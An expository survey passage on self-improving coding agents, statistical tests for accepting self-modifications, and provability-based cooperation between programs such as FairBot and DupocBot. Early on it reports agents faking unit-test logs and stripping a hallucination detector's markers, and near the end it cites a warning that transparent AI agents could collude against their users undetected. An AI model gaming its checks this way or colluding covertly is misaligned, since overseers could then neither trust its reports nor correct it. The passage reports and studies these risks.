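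Some of the improvements carried over to a different model or benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used in the search, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the best one 59.5 per cent. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score. But the agent developed on Polyglot scored little more than one percentage point above the original on that benchmark when Zhang and colleagues ran both with either of two Claude models. The changes were ordinary engineering that a human programmer would also adopt without a proof, such as a tool that edits part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

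The experiments also showed that a test score is good evidence only if the agent cannot interfere with the measurement. Sakana AI, the company where several of the researchers work, reported that one agent had never run its unit tests but wrote a log that made it look as if they had passed. When the researchers set the system to reduce such hallucinations, one agent removed the markers that their detector relied on, and so scored well without solving the problem. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour, and they ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits.

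### Successors

The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, changes how the search chooses which agents to build on. An agent with a high score may have poor descendants, so the system estimates the promise of the agent's clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure, called clade-level metaproductivity, as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the measure's true value could simulate a Gödel machine, under certain assumptions. In practice the system can only estimate the measure from the descendants it has tried, so the theorem supports the measure as a target but guarantees nothing about any particular change.

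Other systems let agents rewrite more. Zhang and colleagues did not let their agents modify the archive or the choice of parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent and Hyperagents let agents edit the modification procedure itself. This brings them closer to Schmidhuber's machine, which could rewrite its own proof searcher, but they have no proof that the new procedure is at least as good as the old one.

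### Statistical tests between proof and benchmarking

A system that keeps every change with a higher score will keep some that scored higher by luck. Running a statistical test on each change does not remove the problem. If a test passes useless changes 5 per cent of the time, and the tests are independent, there is about an 87 per cent chance that at least one of 40 useless changes will pass. Several groups have therefore looked for acceptance rules that limit errors over the whole course of self-improvement. The idea predates language-model agents. Wu and colleagues credit it to Feng and colleagues, who in 2021 studied rules for approving updates to medical prediction models.

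Wu and colleagues replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate. They fix a total error budget δ, such as 5 per cent, and give the k-th test an allowance αₖ = δ/(k(k+1)). For each evaluation task, let X be the new version's score minus the current version's, which lies between −1 and 1. The test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λX after each task, where λ is a fixed fraction below 1. The system adopts the new version if the stake reaches 1/αₖ. If the new version is no better on average, the stake does not tend to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/αₖ is at most αₖ. (The actual test averages several stakes with different values of λ.) The allowances sum to at most δ however many tests are run, so the probability of ever adopting a change that is no improvement is also at most δ.

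The guarantee requires a fixed measure of utility and evaluation tasks that are a fair sample of what that measure covers. It also requires that the system not be allowed to rewrite a protected layer containing the test, its data and the budget record, a restriction that a Gödel machine does not have.

Wu and colleagues first released their proposal in October 2025. A 2026 revision reports new experiments and no longer counts earlier results on CIFAR-10 images and a simulated lunar lander as certified improvements, because the published graphs do not support them. In one new experiment, a program adjusts how finely it divides an interval when computing integrals. Wu and colleagues ran it 2,000 times, with 40 rounds in each run. When the program kept any change that did better on eight sampled tasks, 76.5 per cent of the runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. With certificates,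 none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but this took nearly nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5 per cent test on each change did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. In another experiment, with simulated changes, the shared budget reduced errors compared with the ordinary test, but nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that had no effect, and it also rejected more useful changes.

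They also tried the method on an image classifier. The first new version gained 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the system adopted it. The second scored 0.4 points higher during development but did no better on fresh comparisons, so the system rejected it. The procedure therefore runs on a real learning system, but two decisions are too few to show how often it errs.

Small improvements are expensive to certify. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is sufficient for a simple version of their test to detect an average gain μ with probability 1 − β:

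> n > (2/μ²) × (√log(1/α) + √log(1/β))²

By this formula, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a gain of one percentage point at α = 0.05 requires about 211,000 paired evaluations. By the tenth test, when the significance threshold has fallen to 0.05/110, it requires about 368,000. Detecting a gain of ten points takes a hundredth as many. Better tests can require fewer evaluations, but the Darwin Gödel Machine evaluated even its best agents on only 200 SWE-bench tasks.

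TRUST, the method in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), has a weaker requirement. It allows some errors, meaning accepted changes that lower the true score by at least a margin ε, but keeps their expected share of all accepted changes at or below a chosen level q. Each acceptance increases the allowance for later tests, and a language model assigns more of it to changes that look promising. The guarantee does not depend on the language model's judgement, because the model sets each test's allowance before the test begins and cannot exceed the total remaining.

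Gao and colleagues compared five acceptance rules on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two language models, for 30 rounds and five random seeds. PACE, another method from 2026, controls the error of each test separately. The averages over all six combinations are:

| Acceptance rule | Gain in test score (points) | Accepted changes that were no improvement |
|---|---|---|
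| Keep any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| Wu and colleagues, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% |
| Wu and colleagues, Bernstein test | 0.0 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

The strictest rules accepted almost no changes, so they made few errors and little progress. Although nearly half the changes the crude rule kept were no improvement, it finished only about one point behind TRUST overall and beat it in two of the six combinations. Its scores fell further during the runs, by an average of 8.5 points in the worst combination, compared with 0.3 for TRUST. On tasks like these, later changes mostly make up for bad ones.

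TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. The experiments used ε = 0.10 and q = 0.30, so the theorem allows up to 30 per cent of accepted changes, on average, to lower performance by ten points or more. It does not count a nine-point drop as an error, and a series of these could ruin an agent. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. The theorem also relies on a correction for reusing test questions, and Gao and colleagues do not know how to determine from data how large it should be.

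### What testing gives up

A better benchmark score is evidence about the sampled tasks and, if the sample is fair, about similar ones. A proof covers every case the axioms allow, including ones nobody would have thought to test. This difference matters most for rare disasters. Even with no errors in 2,000 runs, Wu and colleagues can only put the true error rate below about 0.19 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 3.8 million error-free runs. Their certificate also concerns the average score, so a change could pass while making a rare catastrophe more likely.

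Testing is also a poor guide to effects that take a long time to appear. Schmidhuber observed that an agent has only one life, so it cannot try out a way of living to the end and then choose another. His target theorem compares entire futures, including all later rewrites, while the statistical certificates compare two fixed versions on the tasks available now. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, repeated self-improvement could make the problem worse with every generation.

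A proof is only as reliable as its axioms. If a Gödel machine's axioms misdescribe its environment, it can prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial and will then carry it out. A test at least runs the new code, so it can reveal a mistake in the designers' assumptions about the world.

The main argument for testing is that an agent that insists on proof would pass up almost every improvement it could make. Schmidhuber accepted that his machine must ignore changes whose value it cannot prove, but thought this no great loss, since humans could not do much without a proof either. The Darwin Gödel Machine is good evidence against him. None of its changes came with a proof, and several of them helped with models and benchmarks that were not used in the search. The experiment with integrals shows how excessive caution can hurt performance. A program that rejected every change, as a Gödel machine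 would if it never found a proof, made no errors but solved 47 per cent of its tasks, compared with 78 per cent for the program that used certificates.

The strength of this argument depends on how much harm a mistake can do. A bad coding agent in an isolated environment does little harm, and its parent is still in the archive. Testing is much harder to defend for a change that disables the agent's safeguards or cannot be undone. Wu and colleagues already exclude some such changes by preventing the system from modifying the test, and Zhang and colleagues suggest including a part that cannot be modified and can halt the rest of the system. Proving that a rewrite leaves such a part alone is a much smaller task than proving that the rewrite is beneficial, so an agent could test whether its changes are useful and still need a proof that they stay within bounds.

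## The case for cooperation by proof between programs that read each other

An agent that deals with a stranger only once has no record of the stranger's past behaviour and no chance to run a test. But if the stranger is a program whose code the agent can read, the agent may be able to prove what the stranger will do. Open-source game theory studies games between programs that can read each other's source code, and its standard example is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gets a player one more point whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

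### Program equilibrium

Suppose each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then outputs a move. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave that name to a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by submitting a different one. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A player can therefore submit the following program:

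> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described the same program in the 1980s, and Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

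But CliqueBot cooperates with hardly anyone. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of the two copies makes the other defect. Two programmers working independently are very unlikely to write identical files. Giving CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents would help only with programs its programmer had thought of. CliqueBot could instead run its opponent's code, but if the opponent does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither reaches a decision.

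### FairBot

FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if one exists and defects otherwise. Because the proofs can be any length, FairBot is strictly speaking one of Barasz and colleagues' arithmetical formulas, not a program.

It is not obvious what two FairBots will do. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, since each program is waiting for a proof about the other. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that they cooperate. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The two may be in different programming languages. The proof given by Barasz and colleagues runs as follows:

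1. PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B, by inspection of the two programs.
2. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

So the proofs the two programs are looking for exist, and both programs cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a machine-learning paper, repeats this argument for two identical FairBots.

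Löb's theorem also prevents an agent from trusting an equally strong successor. That agent could not obtain the conditional □φ → φ for claims it had not proved. For FairBots, φ is the claim that they cooperate, and their code makes the conditional true because they cooperate if there is a proof that they do. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of φ. In an introductory note that MIRI released in 2015, Patrick LaVictoire explains that the theorem keeps turning up because it illustrates what happens when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

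FairBots cooperate with each other because cooperation is the move for which they require a proof. Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. If two programs each defect when they can prove that their opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate, then PA proves that if there is a proof that both defect, both defect. It follows by Löb's theorem that both defect.

FairBot is also unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so it never cooperates with a program that defects. A player facing FairBot therefore gets at most 1 by defecting but gets 3 by submitting another FairBot, so two FairBots are a program equilibrium.

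A consistent proof system is not enough to protect FairBot from exploitation. If FairBot uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, it can be exploited by a program that cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction. FairBot cooperates because its axiom implies that the opponent will too, but the opponent defects because PA is consistent. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot with this axiom would still cooperate with one that uses PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both can prove whatever PA proves, which is enough for the Löbian argument.

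### Modal agents and how to work out their moves

FB(X) means "FairBot cooperates with X", and X(FB) means "X cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's rule is FB(X) ↔ □X(FB). Barasz and colleagues define a wider class of programs, modal agents, whose rules are formulas of the provability logic GL. A rule can refer to what the opponent does against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, but only inside a □. The simplest examples are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because modal agents treat two opponents alike whenever PA proves that the two always behave alike.

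The advantage of this restriction is that anyone can work out a match by hand. Imagine a row of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, in each of which every program either cooperates (C) or defects (D). The rule for the box is:

> □φ holds at world n if φ holds at every world with a lower number.

World 0 has no lower worlds, so every statement that begins with a box holds there, even □⊥, which means that PA proves a contradiction. To find the outcome of the match, one fills in the worlds in order and takes the move that persists.

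When FairBot plays FairBot, both cooperate at world 0, because "it is provable that the opponent cooperates" holds there automatically. The statement also holds at world 1, because the opponent cooperated at world 0, so both cooperate again. The same happens at every later world, so the outcome is mutual cooperation.

DefectBot defects in every world. FairBot cooperates with it at world 0, again because every boxed statement holds there. But from world 1 onwards there is always a lower world in which DefectBot defected, so FairBot defects, and D is the move that persists.

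A persistent move always exists. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* explains that □φ can change only once as the numbers increase, because it becomes false just after φ first fails and stays false. A modal agent's rule contains finitely many boxes, so its move can change only finitely often.

The worlds also show what each formal system can prove. World 0 stands for the possibility that PA is inconsistent and proves everything, which PA cannot rule out. PA+1 rules it out, and PA+2, which adds that PA+1 is consistent, also rules out world 1. PA proves exactly those sentences about modal agents' moves that hold at every world, while PA+1 proves exactly those that hold from world 1 onwards. So PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot. Since all these systems are in fact consistent, the move a program actually makes is its persistent one, whatever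 it does in the early worlds.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3 points, when it could defect and get 4. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake rather than decency. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital but does not. On paper the virus is "cooperating", but nobody with a cold would go out and infect their friends in return. Many things in the world behave like CooperateBot in this sense without being agents to whom one owes anything.

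They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent X if it meets two conditions:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

In symbols, PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)). Here ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, which is false only at world 0, so the second condition does not depend on what X does there.

FairBot defects against DefectBot from world 1 onwards, so it always satisfies PrudentBot's second condition. PrudentBot and FairBot then each cooperate if there is a proof that the other cooperates, just like two FairBots, so they cooperate at every world. PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot from world 1 onwards, so it cooperates with itself for the same reason.

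CooperateBot satisfies the first condition at every world. But it cooperates even with DefectBot, so the statement inside the second box fails at world 1. The box becomes false at world 2, and PrudentBot defects from there on. The table gives the moves of the program named first.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
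| FairBot against CooperateBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D |

If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, its test of whether an opponent defects against DefectBot would include world 0. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, so it would fail the test, and PrudentBot would defect against it from world 1 onwards. PrudentBot would also defect against itself. In terms of proofs, an inconsistent PA would prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with it, so proving that FairBot defects requires assuming that PA is consistent.

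The test against a third program is also necessary. Suppose PA proves that some agent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then cooperates with that agent at every world, as CooperateBot does. An agent whose action depends only on how its opponent behaves towards it must therefore cooperate with both.

No modal agent is the best possible one, including PrudentBot. For example, TrollBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot but not with PrudentBot or FairBot. More generally, Barasz and colleagues state that for any two modal agents that ever behave differently, a third cooperates with one and defects against the other. They doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they could not turn this into a precise standard by which PrudentBot is best.

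### Sensitivity to the details of the proof search

Cooperation no longer depends on the exact text of a program, but it can still depend on what the program tries to prove. A comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a variant that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so its rule has □□ where FairBot's has □. The variant is unexploitable and cooperates with itself and with FairBot. But it cooperates with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1, so PA+1 cannot prove that the variant defects against DefectBot, and PrudentBot therefore defects against the variant. Against the variant, FairBot gets 3 points and PrudentBot gets 1, which is a counterexample to the claim that PrudentBot dominates FairBot, made in the article *Modal combat* in the online encyclopaedia Arbital.

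PrudentBot can cooperate with this variant if it uses PA+2 for its second condition, and Barasz and colleagues recommend a much stronger system than PA+1 for this sort of reason. But whatever PA+n the designer chooses, PrudentBot will fail to cooperate with a variant that has n+1 boxes, such as three boxes for PA+2.

According to the same comment, among programs whose rules have no nested boxes and no test against third parties, FairBot is essentially the only one that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposed a program that its author later found to be the original FairBot in another form. That program cooperates if PA proves the sentence "if it is provable that I cooperate, then you cooperate".

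Programs of quite different designs can also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, considered four:

- FairBot.
- A program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.
- A version of PrudentBot that requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot with high probability, not with certainty.
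- A program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the result.

The small chance ε of cooperating outright stops two copies of the last program from simulating each other forever, but an opponent can exploit it. An opponent that always defects gets 4 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. This is no better than the 3 points from cooperation as long as ε is at most 2/3.

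Oesterheld proved that any two of the four programs cooperate if PrudentBot's required probability is at most 1 − ε. For FairBot and the copier, he again uses Löb's theorem. If PA proves that the copier cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the copier, since it either cooperates anyway or copies FairBot. PA therefore proves that if the copier provably cooperates, it cooperates, so by Löb's theorem the copier cooperates.

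This is good evidence that cooperation does not require everyone to settle on one design. The □□ variant shows that cooperation is still not guaranteed, so each new pairing needs its own check. Duclaux and colleagues did this with machine-checked proofs for a library of eight programs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

### Too many equilibria

Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. Tennenholtz's second theorem covers any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random. Some program equilibrium yields those payoffs if each player gets at least as much as they could secure when everyone else tries to minimize their payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. So there is an equilibrium in which player 1 always cooperates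 and player 2 tosses a coin, which gives them 1.5 and 3.5 points on average. Each program defects if the other deviates, so player 1 would get at most 1 by deviating. Two DefectBots are also an equilibrium.

FairBot and its relatives partly answer this objection. If one player submits any of Oesterheld's four programs, the other's best possible outcome is mutual cooperation, which it can reach by submitting any of the four, so the players need not agree on a program beforehand. But a player who expects to face DefectBot still gains nothing by submitting FairBot instead of DefectBot.

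The answer also relies on the Prisoner's Dilemma having one obvious fair outcome for both players to aim at. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in other games the players face a bargaining problem that their approach does not help them solve. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* works through several cases. In one, a lone defector gets 10 points, while mutual cooperation still gives each player only 2. Two PrudentBots are an equilibrium and get 2 each. The players could average 5 each if they let chance decide which of them exploits the other, and the post constructs an equilibrium that achieves this, using an infinite family of increasingly complicated agents. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ. Ordinary modal agents have no equilibrium in this game because they cannot randomise their moves, so for any finite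 set of them there is an agent that beats them all. Allowing the agents to randomise restores equilibria.

### Whether anyone would share source code

Companies rarely show each other their software, and people cannot read each other's minds. A player who receives code must also know that it is the code that will run. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their model. They say their theorems do not show that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and that applying the results to governments or corporations would not be straightforward.

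Tennenholtz had a more practical setting in mind, online auctions such as eBay, where users can already leave their bidding to a simple program. A computer that runs such programs for different users could let the programs read each other and guarantee that each one is the program the others have read. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, say that program games can model AI agents, mutually transparent institutions and commitments. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) want to study games between transparent agents even when the people who designed them are not in equilibrium. They conjecture that the logical results may have a simpler form that applies to human institutions.

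Language models have made the setting more realistic, since they can write the programs themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs in place of moves, including in repeated games where they could revise their code. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some maximised the model's own payoff, and some were deceptive. This answers the objection for an agent that hands its decision over to a short program, but it does not show that two language models could prove things about each other. Another program could also read a model's weights, but, as Levine observes, even the engineers who design today's systems often cannot understand how those systems think.

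If AI agents do become this transparent to each other, Levine warns, they could also collude against the people they work for, in ways that humans could neither match nor detect. The Löbian argument holds whether or not the cooperation benefits anyone except the players.

Some people involved in the early work had modest views of it. One agreed in an online discussion that modal agents were a toy problem on which researchers should expect fast progress. A later commenter on Arbital's article wrote that there is probably no deeply useful notion of an optimal modal agent, and that the subject was no longer essential to MIRI's research. A commenter on *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* called the approach "increasingly deprecated". Both commenters preferred to study decision theory with logical inductors, which can assign a probability to an opponent's cooperation before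 anyone has found a proof.

Arbital defends the unlimited proof search as a useful but unrealistic stand-in for a superintelligence. A toy model can be informative if its results hold in more realistic versions. For FairBot, the most important test is whether two programs that must stop searching at some point will find their proofs in time.

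## Cooperation by proof under limited computation and partial information

Two FairBots that search only for proofs up to a fixed length still find the proofs they need, provided the limit is high enough. Critch proved this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* and published a journal version in 2019. His program is FairBot with its search limited to proofs of at most k characters. Later papers call it DupocBot(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Its search always ends, so DupocBot could in principle run.

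Two DupocBots cooperate if their proof search limit is large enough, though most people expect them to reach the limit without finding a proof, and so to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the bots would do, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one by an invalid argument.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

The ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not settle the matter, because the proof it promises may be longer than k characters. Critch's bounded version keeps track of lengths. It applies to any formal system S that can describe every computable function and meets three further conditions:

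- S can write the number k in about log k characters, as binary notation does.
- A proof can introduce an abbreviation and use it afterwards, so it has to write out a long formula only once.
- If a statement has a proof of at most k characters, S can prove that fact in at most ℰ(k) characters, where ℰ is a function that does not grow too fast.

The last condition is a bounded form of the Löb condition □A → □□A. Critch estimated that ℰ(k) would be roughly proportional to k in a well-designed theorem prover, but he did not prove this for any particular system.

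Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and suppose S proves the following:

> For all k, □ₖp(k) → p(k).

If k outgrows ℰ(c log k) for every constant c, the theorem says that S proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem given in the background section. Choose a smaller limit g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that ℰ(g(k)) stays far below k. The diagonal lemma supplies a statement ψ(k) that amounts to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". Then:

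1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. S can also prove, in at most ℰ(g(k)) characters, that it has one.
2. Together these give a proof of p(k). For large k this proof has fewer than k characters, so p(k) is true by assumption.
3. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). This is just what ψ(k) says, so S has proved ψ(k) for all large k.
4. The proof in line 3 covers all large k at once, so its length is fixed. To prove ψ(k) for one particular k, S only has to fill in the number, which takes about log k more characters. For large enough k, the total is below g(k).
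5. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters, and p(k) is true by lines 1 and 2.

The theorem depends on line 4. A limit of a billion takes only 30 binary digits to write down, so as the limit rises, the space available for a proof grows much faster than the proof does.

For two DupocBots, p(k) is the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the program finds it and cooperates, so S proves □ₖp(k) → p(k). By the theorem, both programs cooperate for every k above the threshold. Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs with different limits. The extension requires each program to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and to search further when the other's code is longer.

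### How high the limit must be

The theorem does not give the threshold. Levine poses an open problem for mathematicians: if □P → P has a proof with k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of P need, in terms of k and the length of P? A polynomial answer with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He suggests starting with a weak formal system and two specific programs, and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

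Levine also proposes calculating the threshold for two DupocBots in a specific system, using what he calls "the repaired cooperation argument". He does not explain there what the repair was. One known gap in Critch's argument was the estimate of ℰ. Duclaux and colleagues closed it for a specific system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* by proving that a polynomial of degree 16 is large enough to serve as ℰ. This bound is much weaker than Critch expected, but it suffices because the argument applies ℰ only to proofs that are very short compared with k.

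The theorem guarantees little in practice. As a rough calculation, if ℰ(x) were exactly x¹⁶ and nothing else took up any space, k would have to exceed (log₂ k)¹⁶, which it does for good only from about 3 × 10³² characters. The true threshold may be far lower, since the polynomial is only an upper bound, but an exhaustive search is infeasible even at a few hundred characters. Duclaux and colleagues therefore never run the searches and instead prove what the programs would do.

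### CupodBot and other surprises

Critch, Dennis and Russell study a wider range of programs in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. CupodBot(k), for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", is DupocBot with the two moves exchanged. It defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates even with DefectBot when k is 10, because no proof is that short, but when k is a billion, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

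By the bounded theorem, two CupodBots with a high enough limit defect against each other, just as their unlimited counterparts do. This happens even though CupodBot looks more trusting than DupocBot and never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

Critch, Dennis and Russell list ten open problems, some of which ask what two given programs will do. They argue that it makes little sense to model the designers of such programs as being in equilibrium if the designers cannot predict the outcome of a single game. Their own mistake about a program called DIMCID supports this argument. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". They stated that it would cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everyone once its limit is high enough. The quoted statement is automatically true if DIMCID defects, so a proof that DIMCID defects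 would give it the proof it is looking for, and it would defect. The bounded theorem then implies that it does defect. This also solves one of the ten problems, since DupocBot and DIMCID must both defect when they meet.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Another problem is to determine what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot with the same limit. To solve it, Duclaux and colleagues chose a proof system in which the two moves are interchangeable. Its language is that of arithmetic plus a constant for each move. Its axioms are those of PA, plus one stating that one of the constants is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Proof length is counted in symbols. Swapping the two constants throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

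The outcome follows from this symmetry:

1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it.
2. Exchanging the moves turns each program into the other, and so turns each of these sentences into the other. Either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, and both proofs would have proved something false. The system is sound, so this cannot happen.
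4. Both searches fail. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, so DupocBot always exploits CupodBot. But the proof depends on the system's symmetry. If the system fixed "cooperate" as 0 and "defect" as 1, two corresponding proofs might differ in length, and line 2 would need another argument. Duclaux and colleagues therefore claim the result only for their own system.

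### When a program must prove that a search failed

In this match, each program tries to prove a true sentence, since CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. But each does so only because its proof search fails, and proving that a search failed can take more symbols than the search was allowed.

When a program searches for a proof of at most k symbols and fails, proving what it does as a result can take more than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it defects. Any proof that AntiBot defects must therefore be longer than k symbols, since AntiBot would have found one within the limit.

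This leaves some matches undecided, such as CupodTrollBot against DupocBot. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every program except an exact copy of CupodBot. When it plays DupocBot, its search for a proof that the opponent is CupodBot fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if some proof of at most k symbols shows that this search fails. Otherwise, it defects and exploits CupodTrollBot.

Nobody knows whether the proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues show that if it does, their system can also prove, in about k symbols, that none of its own proofs of up to about k symbols ends in a contradiction. Gödel's second theorem allows the system to prove this limited consistency statement, because it could check all of the finitely many proofs that short, but such a check would be extremely long. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof of the statement needs at least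 kᵋ symbols, for some ε above zero. It is not known whether about k symbols are enough.

The same question affects PrudentBot, which has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. DupocBot defects against DefectBot only because its proof search fails. The unlimited PrudentBot could use the stronger system PA+1, but a bounded program can only raise its limit. If PrudentBot uses the limit k for both of its conditions, it cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy only if there are short enough proofs that the relevant searches fail. Otherwise, both programs in each pair defect.

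### Checking the results in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues checked all their results in Lean 4, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program called the kernel verifies every step. The development has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. About 96,000 lines concern the bound on ℰ, which Critch had covered with a short estimate. Twelve programs form 78 pairs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. The development settles 69 of these pairs, and the other nine depend on the open question about failed searches.

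Language models wrote the proofs, but the kernel checks them, so readers don't have to trust the models. They do have to trust the kernel and an existing Lean library of formal logic, as well as ten definitions, such as those of proof length and of one program playing another. If a definition were wrong, the theorems would still be valid, but they would be about something other than the intended game.

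*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a related ICML 2026 paper, describes a separate version with nine programs. People first stated all 45 outcomes and proved them by hand in Lean. An automated pipeline that turns plain-language descriptions of strategies into checked theorems then re-proved 40 of them without help. Because the outcomes were already known, this is weaker evidence about how the pipeline would do on matches whose outcome nobody knows.

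### Which programs do well

With the outcomes in hand, Duclaux and colleagues asked which programs players would choose. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. The players choose from eight programs, and may choose at random:

- CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot.
- TitForTatBot, which does whatever its opponent does to CooperateBot.
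- DBot, which does the opposite of what its opponent does to DefectBot.
- OBot, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot, which defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with any others that cooperate with CooperateBot or with a further test program.

This game has 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points that can be mixed to obtain all the others. They fall into three separate components. The players always cooperate in 16 of these equilibria and always defect in four. In the remaining one, each player cooperates with probability 11/18 and gets 1.5 points on average.

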